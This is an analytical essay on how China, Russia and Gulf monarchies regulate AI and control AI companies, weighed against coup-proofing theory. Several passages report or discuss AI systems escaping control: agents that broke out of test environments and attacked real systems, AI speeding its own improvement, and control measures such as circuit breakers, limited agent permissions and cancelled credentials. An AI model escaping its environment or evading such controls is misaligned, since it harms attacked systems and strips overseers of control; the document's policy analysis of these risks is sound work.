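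| Human-like AI rules, July 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence | Respond to risks, let users leave | Not among the stated aims |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advice | AI that improves itself faster than humans can control | Limit and identify agents | Preface and a principle |

### Binding rules follow the audience

The 2022 rules apply to recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on an app. Companies must assess the security of their own systems and update their filings when the systems change. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a major update can also trigger an official security review. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a first batch of filings in August 2022, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

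The filing rule covers services based on their possible effect on the public. A simple video app with a huge audience has to file because it could be used to spread a slogan or tell people where to gather. A far more capable system doesn't have to file if only a few engineers use it.

The generative AI measures of 2023 extended this approach to chatbots. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Services that could shape opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. But the measures apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without meeting these requirements. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first. A government that mainly feared a rival machine would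 probably have regulated those systems first.

IAPP's *China's new AI rules* finds that China's earlier regulations concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on AI that acts autonomously. Politically sensitive content has been the main reason for the country's binding AI rules, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

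China's July 2026 rules cover chatbots and digital characters that imitate people. Five agencies issued them, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions two growing problems behind the rules, information security and users' emotional dependence. Article 13 requires providers to notice promptly when users face a security risk and to take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies this requirement as consumer protection. Article 19 requires a convenient way to end the conversation.

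*New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that the stated aims also include national security. A chatbot that millions of lonely people trust could influence their politics as well as their moods. Harari's warning about manipulation is similar, but he worries about an AI that wins the leader's trust, and an exit button would not be enough to protect a leader.

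### How loss of control moved up the list

In its first framework, TC260 recommended few measures against AI that seeks power. It listed the risk under ethics, where the first countermeasure is to filter training data and verify outputs. It gave more attention to risks that people cause, such as foreign "cognitive warfare", stolen algorithms and deliberately planted backdoors. Of the listed risks, backdoors are the closest to a hidden loyalty. The committee also counted foreign restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk of AI systems.

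The same document uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for something that improper use or an outside attack can cause in a self-driving car or a power grid. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes and people no longer being able to manage the machine. The first meaning covers both a brake failure and a coup by robots. A count of how often Chinese officials mention loss of control will therefore include many malfunctions.

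"Controllable" is ambiguous too. Xi told the Politburo on 25 April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that officials must keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same speech he called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning products that foreign governments cannot cut off. The published summary of the speech does not mention machines that act against their operators. But Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who briefed the Politburo that day, warned a few months later that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. He may well have given the Politburo the same warning in April.

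In September 2025 the second framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes its warning that a sudden leap in intelligence that leads to AI "vying with humanity for control" cannot be ruled out. The framework recommends human control at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second version has more than 30 measures, including logs of what a system does and ways to restore an earlier version of the system.

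Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, although it is not binding and its official English translation might suggest that it was written to reassure foreigners. They point out that officials released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and that the first framework had led to a plan for technical standards within four months. Their argument is convincing about standards but less so about priorities, because a list of nearly 30 risks does not show which ones worry the leaders most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-linked think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

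Officials became more specific in 2026. The May policy on AI agents says users should keep the final decision, and China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. On 1 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) stated in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this exceeds their ability to foresee and control it.

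Under the new framework's long appendix on agents, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and should get a person's approval before doing anything high-risk. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (roughly, "China's chilling warning about AI risks"), a South Korean commentary, compares these precautions to managing staff. An autocrat would recognise most of them, because he already limits what each of his officers can do alone. But the framework is for organisations that use agents and does not discuss how to protect a leader from his own agents.

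The commentary concludes that Americans mostly worry about technology escaping human control, while Chinese officials worry about it escaping the order of the state and society. This simplification is useful, but it makes China sound more united than it is. Each Chinese office tends to focus on the danger it is responsible for. The standards committee writes about runaway systems and the internet regulator about content. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

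### Russia's fear of foreign AI

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024 to cover large generative models. Many of the problems it lists are shortages, above all of computing power and trained people, and it blames unfriendly states for restricting access to technology. Its remedy is "technological sovereignty", which means relying mainly on Russian AI. The strategy also says that AI must not take over moral choices, and that a person or an organisation is always responsible for the consequences. It aims for 80 percent of citizens to trust AI by 2030, up from 55 percent in 2022, which suggests that officials do not see AI as a likely usurper.

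Russia's information security doctrine of December 2016 says that foreign intelligence services use information to destabilise countries from within, and that outsiders are trying to erode traditional values, especially among the young. It also describes dependence on foreign technology as a problem. The national security strategy of July 2021 says that large internet companies want to monopolise the internet and censor what people see. It presents AI as a way to improve information security, not as a threat.

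Putin has applied the same ideas to chatbots. In November 2023 he told an AI conference in Moscow that some Western systems ignore or cancel Russian culture, and that letting foreign products dominate in Russia would be dangerous. Two years later he said at the same conference that language models can shape the values and outlook of whole countries, so Russia could not allow "critical dependence" on foreign ones.

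Putin has been less clear when asked directly about dangers from AI itself. During his televised phone-in of December 2023, a computer-generated double with his face and voice asked whether he had many doubles and what he thought of the dangers of AI. Putin replied that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that he would be that person. He was more serious in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024, saying that countries would need an international agreement once they recognised a threat from the uncontrolled development of AI. He compared this with the agreements on nuclear weapons but did not say that the threat already existed.

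The clearest Russian reference to loss of control is in a voluntary code of ethics that leading companies signed in October 2021. It has a clause on AI that repeatedly improves itself, and encourages signatories to cooperate in preventing threats from "strong" AI. It adds that the state should control the use of strong AI. The code is therefore more specific than the phrase "human control", which leaves open which humans are meant, and its choice of the state is the one a coup-proofing ruler would make.

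Russia had no general AI law at the end of 2025. A 2024 law requires companies that test AI under special legal exemptions to carry insurance against harming people, so it deals with public safety rather than threats to the regime. The state has used AI freely against its opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

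### Why the two countries' worries differ

Both governments want AI that supports official values, and both describe foreign influence as a danger. They differ most over their own companies and over AI that acts by itself. China regulates its domestic platforms in detail because they reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas Russia mainly criticizes foreign platforms in its doctrine. Chinese officials have discussed loss of control over AI in three successive frameworks, while in Russia the subject appears only in a voluntary code and a few remarks by the president.

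The state of each country's AI industry probably explains much of this difference. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, so a Chinese official can imagine one escaping from a Chinese data centre. Russia is well behind and has more reason to worry about who owns the models its people use. Russian leaders may start to write like Chinese ones if Russian companies catch up. China's regulators also publish a new framework every September, so the number of documents may exaggerate the difference.

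Neither government has publicly described AI as a possible rival to its own leader. China has come closest, with phrases about control over "humans" or "humanity". Sheehan and Singer interpret this as fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. That follows logically, because the party consists of humans, but it is their inference. TC260's experts could have taken the idea of AI seizing control from Western researchers, who used similar phrases years earlier.

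### What the silence proves

An official who wrote that a machine might depose Xi would be admitting that Xi could be deposed. The absence of such statements is therefore weak evidence that leaders don't fear AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a leadership fears AI as a rival, and that a leadership with this fear would publish it only 5 percent of the time. Finding nothing in print should then lower the outsider's estimate to 29 percent. If a leadership with this fear would publish it 60 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 15 percent.

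Every autocrat has reason to fear his subordinates, yet official doctrine rarely mentions this before they act. Russia's 2021 security strategy did not mention the risk that the head of a private army might march on Moscow. When Yevgeny Prigozhin did so in June 2023, Putin called it treason on television the next morning. In October 2017 a senior Chinese official publicly accused six fallen politicians, including Bo Xilai and Sun Zhengcai, of plotting to usurp the party's leadership, but the party had already expelled or jailed them. Both governments can speak of a threat to the leader once they have a culprit to blame. No AI system has yet tried to overthrow a leader, so we should expect doctrine to omit the possibility whether or not leaders fear it.

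Secret rules would be better evidence than published doctrine of whether a ruler fears AI as a rival. A ruler who did would start by restricting it in his own office, for example by forbidding aides to use it to summarise his intelligence reports or draft his orders. He would have good reason to keep such rules secret, because plotters could learn from them which systems he uses.

The public texts suggest that Chinese officials take runaway AI seriously enough to plan for it, but so far they have used the law mainly to control what people read and whether they can organise. The leadership may fear popular unrest more than AI, or it may have started with the problem it already knew how to regulate. The texts give some support to the view that autocrats favour controllable AI, though officials can want the power to shut down any AI system without seeing AI as a rival.

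### What they have agreed abroad

On 16 November 2024 Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a treaty, and neither side offered a way to verify the commitment. Xi gave up little by agreeing, since he is unlikely to want a machine to make that decision for him.

Qi, a scholar at Peking University, calls the statement an important political foundation but notes that the problem extends beyond who decides to launch, because militaries are building AI into many parts of the systems that collect warnings, analyse them and advise commanders. A president who personally ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still have kept the promise. The statement also does not cover police, guards or conventional weapons, so both leaders can still automate the forces that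 would matter in a coup.

Russia was not a party to it and has resisted limits on military AI elsewhere. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed.

The United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by May 2026, when a briefing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic about it. After Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington in September, the two governments announced a formal dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and Beijing writes "AI". According to Mint's *US-China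 AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but it did not adopt the term.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one side might notify the other when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks, but he doubts that relations currently allow much more. He argued before the summit, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that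 Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.

The results so far are modest. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders' reported agreement that month on military AI did not appear in writing.

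Even with a working channel to Washington, Beijing would be more likely to report some AI failures than others. If a commercial agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American hospital, Beijing would have good reason to call, because the attack could look deliberate if it stayed silent. But if the system that guards the party leadership stopped obeying orders, calling would reveal to a rival government that Xi was unprotected, so he would probably try to fix the problem before anyone abroad found out.

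## How rulers control AI companies in China, Russia and the Gulf

If the AI that guarded a ruler stopped obeying him, he would have to ask the company that built it for help. The company's managers would then know that he was unprotected, and they might be the only people who could fix the AI. A ruler who fears coups therefore has reason to treat an AI company much as he treats an army.

The theory of coup-proofing suggests that a ruler would keep several labs in competition so that he could replace any of them, and put relatives or old associates in charge. He would place informers in each lab who did not report to its managers. He would also stop the founders from building a political following, and limit their wealth and travel so that they could not buy supporters or sell secrets abroad.

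Governments have reasons besides a fear of coups to do most of these things. Competition lowers prices, large lenders can cause financial crises, and American companies will pay a great deal for foreign engineers and what they know. The most useful evidence is therefore any detail that a fear of coups would explain but these other reasons would not.

### Jack Ma's speech and its consequences

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, had just set the price for what he called the largest share listing in history. According to the translation on Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for old people and accused China's banks of thinking like pawnshops. He also complained that regulators removed the risk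 from their own departments but made the whole economy riskier.

Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin. According to Fortune (2020), the exchange cited changes in financial technology rules and other "major issues", and Ant was confirming guests for its celebration party only hours before the suspension.

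Competition officials raided Alibaba next, on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021 they fined it 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms, a practice known as exclusive dealing. The fine equalled 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). Three days later officials called in 34 internet companies and told them to correct their bad practices within a month and promise publicly to obey the law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

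Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months after the speech and later spent long periods abroad. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. Regulators fined Ant a further 7.12 billion yuan that July. But on 17 February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. A week later Alibaba, which by then made some of China's best AI models, said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

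Financial risk explains much of this. Ant had lent to nearly half a billion people but kept only about 2 percent of the loans on its own books. Banks, many of them state-owned, supplied most of the money and would have borne most of the losses. Regulators published draft rules on 2 November that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of such joint loans. Many governments would want a rule like that, but most would have introduced it before approving the listing.

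The competition case had substance too, since regulators elsewhere also punish exclusive dealing. But it ended unusually quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* reports that Alibaba gave up its rights to comment, defend itself and have a hearing, and that the decision came four days after the formal charges. Google, by contrast, spent years fighting its European fines in court.

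Another explanation is closer to coup-proofing. More than a dozen Chinese officials and government advisers told The Wall Street Journal that Xi was uneasy about who would profit from Ant's listing. An investigation that began before Ma's speech had found investors with links to political families outside Xi's circle. One was Boyu Capital, which a grandson of former leader Jiang Zemin helped found. Boyu invested through a chain of three other companies, the last of which owned nearly 1 percent of Ant. At the valuation investors expected, that stake would have been worth about $3 billion, though outsiders don't know how much of it belonged to Boyu.

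If these officials were right, Xi worried less about Ma seizing power than about families who had lost influence getting the money to win it back. This would be coup-proofing in the ordinary sense. But the officials spoke anonymously, and they also said Xi disliked seeing princelings get rich while he was trying to reduce poverty. Ant replied that its prospectus had fully disclosed its shareholders.

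Xi also treated Ma differently from his generals, whom the party expelled and prosecuted. Ma lost control of Ant but kept a large fortune, and he returned to favour once China needed Alibaba's AI. Less useful critics fared worse. Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property developer whose essay seemed to call Xi a clown, had been sentenced to 18 years in prison for corruption a month before Ma spoke. Other founders could learn from both cases that they might grow rich again but should not criticise the government in public.

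### Golden shares and party cells

A golden share is a small state holding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company owned by several state bodies, including a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok. The purchase gave that company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in the social network Weibo and in subsidiaries of Alibaba. A 1 percent stake earns little money, but a director learns of the company's plans early and can object before it carries them out.

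Most of the known golden shares are in businesses that publish news, videos or users' posts, so they probably serve the same purpose as China's content rules. A ruler who mainly feared AI models would want a director at every company with a powerful model, whether or not the company had a large audience.

Party cells are far more common. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a branch wherever at least three members work, and official figures put branches in 73 percent of private companies at the end of 2017. Members hold meetings and study the leader's speeches. A branch can also tell the party what is happening inside a company, but it is a poor way to spy on managers because its secretary is often one of them. ByteDance's party secretary, for example, was also a vice-president. Beria's representatives in the Soviet nuclear plants, by contrast, worked for him rather than for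 the plants.

In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, announced that it would open offices inside major internet companies, mainly to deal with fraud and online rumours. The country's AI labs may well have informers too, but there is no good public evidence of how many there are or whether they look for plots against Xi.

China has several competing labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi. The government did not set out to create this rivalry, just as no president arranged the one among leading US labs. In 2017 the Chinese government gave several large companies their own fields of AI, with Baidu getting driverless cars, Alibaba city management and Tencent medical imaging. That made each company harder to replace in its field, whereas counterbalancing would have set them up as rivals in the same one.

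Xi has not put relatives in charge of China's AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from a hedge fund, and Xi invited him to a meeting in February 2025 because DeepSeek had already succeeded.

### Who may leave the country

China has restricted its AI researchers' travel in steps. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI executives and researchers to avoid visiting the United States and its allies, but had not banned such trips. According to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, officials feared that travellers would reveal how far China's AI had advanced, or that a foreign government would detain them and use them in negotiations.

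By May 2026 some employees of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private companies needed official approval for any foreign trip. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that officials choose people, including founders, researchers and executives, for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. China had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies.

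From 15 September, the State Council's regulations on leaving and entering China gave officials a clearer legal basis for exit bans. Ministries can bar citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans for some other offences must last between six months and three years, but the regulations set no maximum for this one. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can keep it secret from the person banned if disclosure might affect national security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how widely China applies the rules only from actual cases.

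Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Hong Kong news service etnet notes that it was unclear whether this covered every executive on the list. Rush Doshi, an American specialist on China, believed such limits had never applied to families before, though Lianhe Zaobao reports that relatives of people in other restricted groups had faced similar ones.

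China has good reason to fear losing its AI researchers. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies offer salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Carnegie Endowment figures cited by Lianhe Zaobao show that 1,729 more top AI researchers left China than arrived in 2025, while the United States gained 2,145. China had this net loss even though the share of AI researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the country rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025.

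Family ties strongly affect whether engineers emigrate, and those who would have to leave their children behind are much less likely to go. In 2024 Microsoft offered to move 1,000 of its best engineers in China to other countries, and only about a third accepted. Some of the rest joined Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their relatives.

These travel limits fit a fear of defection better than a fear of coups. Rulers have often sent dangerous men abroad to be rid of them, as Hafez al-Asad did with his brother Rifaat after their confrontation in 1984. Keeping an engineer in China would help stop him from taking secrets to California, but it would not protect Xi from a coup unless the police also watched the engineer closely. Hussein Kamel's flight from Iraq with his wife shows why a ruler might restrict relatives too.

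### Meta and Manus

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent, in March 2025. After raising money from American investors, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and stopped serving customers in China. On 29 December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Butterfly Effect for about $2 billion.

Several Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March they summoned Manus's leaders to Beijing and barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the government ordered the companies to undo the purchase, although they had already completed it and Meta had built the technology into some of its products. Beijing had earlier called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion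 acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

Manus became independent again on 1 September. Its former shareholders, including the Chinese company Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion, and its founders resumed control, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) (roughly, "Manus formally resumes independent operation with founders back at the helm"). Tencent took only a minority stake, and the company was to stay in Singapore. Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) (roughly, "Beijing to lift travel ban on AI company's founders") cites an August Financial Times report that China planned to let the founders travel again. By the end of September, Manus was hiring people to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

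A person familiar with the order told the Financial Times that it was meant to deter similar sales and strengthen Beijing's position before a summit with Donald Trump. The outcome fits this explanation, since a government that saw the founders as a political threat would hardly have given them back their company and let it stay abroad. Manus also had no service in China that could have influenced the public.

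In October China proposed a broader measure to keep technology at home, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that this would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the draft would not cover open-source technology, which anyone can already download, including Chinese generals who might plot a coup. The measure would do more to keep unpublished technology from foreign competitors than to keep capable AI from Xi's subordinates.

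### Russia's bank and its search engine

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is one of two companies that lead AI development in the country. It helped to draft the national AI strategy of 2019 and makes GigaChat, a Russian rival to ChatGPT. The state owns just over half of the bank. Its head since 2007 is German Gref, a former economy minister who has known Vladimir Putin since they both worked in St Petersburg in the 1990s. Gref's position fits the prediction that a ruler will choose trusted people to run AI companies, but he was appointed long before Sberbank was seen as an AI developer.

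Yandex, which began as a search engine, was private and had foreign shareholders, so the Kremlin took longer to bring it under control. In 2009 Yandex gave Sberbank a golden share that could block the sale of a large stake. In 2019, when parliament was considering a limit on foreign ownership, Yandex replaced this arrangement with a new foundation that could stop anyone from acquiring a stake of 10 percent or more.

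Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the compromise. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, resigned in 2022 after the European Union sanctioned him, and called the invasion "barbaric" the following year. Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister and another of Putin's associates from St Petersburg, joined the company as an adviser. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5 billion. The government required foreign owners to sell at no more than half the market value. The buyers were a group of Yandex managers, a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil, and companies owned by three less prominent businessmen.

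Foreign shareholders wanted to leave Russia because of the war and sanctions, which is enough to explain the sale without a fear of a coup. But none of the buyers appears to have a political following, and no single member of Putin's circle openly received the whole company. A ruler who wanted to keep an important business away from a potential rival might well choose such buyers, though the Kremlin may also have wanted to keep people under sanctions out of the deal.

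Putin's family has a smaller role. Katerina Tikhonova, whom the US Treasury identifies as his daughter, became head of a new AI institute at Moscow State University in 2020, but Sberbank and Yandex develop the leading Russian models. Vladimir Kiriyenko, the son of a senior Kremlin official, has run the social media company VK since December 2021.

Russia's security services have more direct power over technology companies. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VKontakte, lost control of it in 2014 after refusing, by his account, to give the FSB, the domestic security service, data on Ukrainian protesters. A Moscow court fined Yandex in 2023 for failing to share users' information with the security services. Since September 2023 the FSB has had the right to access taxi companies' records around the clock, including those of Yandex's taxi service. These records would help it follow an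 officer to a secret meeting, but also find an ordinary dissident or draft dodger.

Russia's FSB can also imprison executives. In September 2021 it arrested Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the cybersecurity company Group-IB, and a court later sentenced him to 14 years for treason. He denied the charge. The trial was secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether he was a spy or was punished for criticizing the government or for knowing too much about hackers with ties to officials.

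Russia has done less than China to force its engineers to stay. About 100,000 technology workers had left by the end of 2022, according to the responsible minister. The government offered cheap mortgages and draft exemptions to those who stayed, and did not ban the whole profession from travelling. These policies suggest that it worried more about a shortage of skilled workers than about those workers plotting against it.

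### Princes in charge

The Gulf monarchies rely much more openly on family. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the president's brother and national security adviser. He chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, an investment company that G42 and a state fund set up in 2024. MGX has invested in OpenAI and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build giant data centres. Tahnoon also heads the government council on advanced technology and one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. He therefore influences AI policy, AI funding and the companies that receive it.

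In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who governs on behalf of his elderly father, personally controls the AI company Humain. He launched it in May 2025 and chairs both the company and its main owner, the Public Investment Fund. He had already removed relatives who controlled armed forces. In 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince, and later that year he had another cousin, Prince Mutaib, dismissed as head of the National Guard and detained.

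These arrangements resemble the "community of trust" that Quinlivan found in Middle Eastern armies. But in the Gulf, relatives are also the people most likely to replace a ruler. Tahnoon's father took power in Abu Dhabi from his brother in 1966, and the Saudi royal family replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal in 1964. If Abu Dhabi's current ruler feared this above all, he would not let his brother Tahnoon advise on security while also overseeing AI and so much money.

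The UAE's president may have reduced the danger by dividing power among his relatives. In March 2023 he made his son crown prince of Abu Dhabi and gave his brothers other senior posts, with Tahnoon becoming one of two deputy rulers. Another brother, Mansour, chairs Mubadala, the state fund that helped Tahnoon's G42 create MGX. The UAE also has AI developers outside G42, at the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. This gives the president some choice of supplier, though the two groups may have arisen from ordinary competition for prestige and funds.

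Foreigners do much of the technical work in the UAE's AI industry. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, and American companies supply most of the advanced chips. A foreign manager has no tribe or regiment to support him and could hardly make himself ruler. The UAE used the same approach in its army when it put a retired Australian general, Mike Hindmarsh, in command of the Presidential Guard. But most of the UAE's population is foreign, so it would hire many foreigners even if its rulers didn't fear a coup.

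The princes also oversee AI because Gulf rulers and their close relatives chair most of their countries' large investments, including property, airlines and football clubs, and AI has become one of the largest. Both countries also need American permission to import advanced chips, and a senior prince can negotiate with Washington and promise that the chips won't reach China. Family control of AI is consistent with coup-proofing, but these families would probably have taken charge of it even if they had no fear of a coup.

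### What democracies do as well

Leaders who have little reason to fear a coup take many similar measures.

| Measure | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large competition fine | Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan, 2021 | Google, €4.34 billion in the European Union, 2018 |
| Golden share | ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | U.S. Steel, where the US president gained a veto over some decisions in 2025 |
| Undoing a completed foreign purchase | Manus, 2026 | Grindr, a dating app that the US government made its Chinese owner sell in 2020 |
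| Controls on travel | Chinese AI staff need approval | Americans with security clearances must report foreign trips |

AI companies also face supervision outside autocracies. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Any of these measures is therefore weak evidence of coup-proofing.

Autocracies often use harsher versions of these controls. American rules do not normally require an AI executive's children to get permission to go on holiday, and Google could challenge its fine before independent judges. But a ruler without courts or a free press to restrain him can use harsher methods whatever his purpose. Xi might restrict families simply because it is an effective way to keep engineers in China and nobody can stop him.

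If the anonymous officials described the investigation accurately, the investigators' interest in which political families stood to profit from Ant is the clearest sign of coup-proofing in these cases. A regulator worried only about bad loans would need to know how much capital the shareholders had and where it came from, but not whether their relatives had once been Xi's rivals. However, the investigation concerned the owners' money and connections, and Ant's main business was payments and loans rather than AI.
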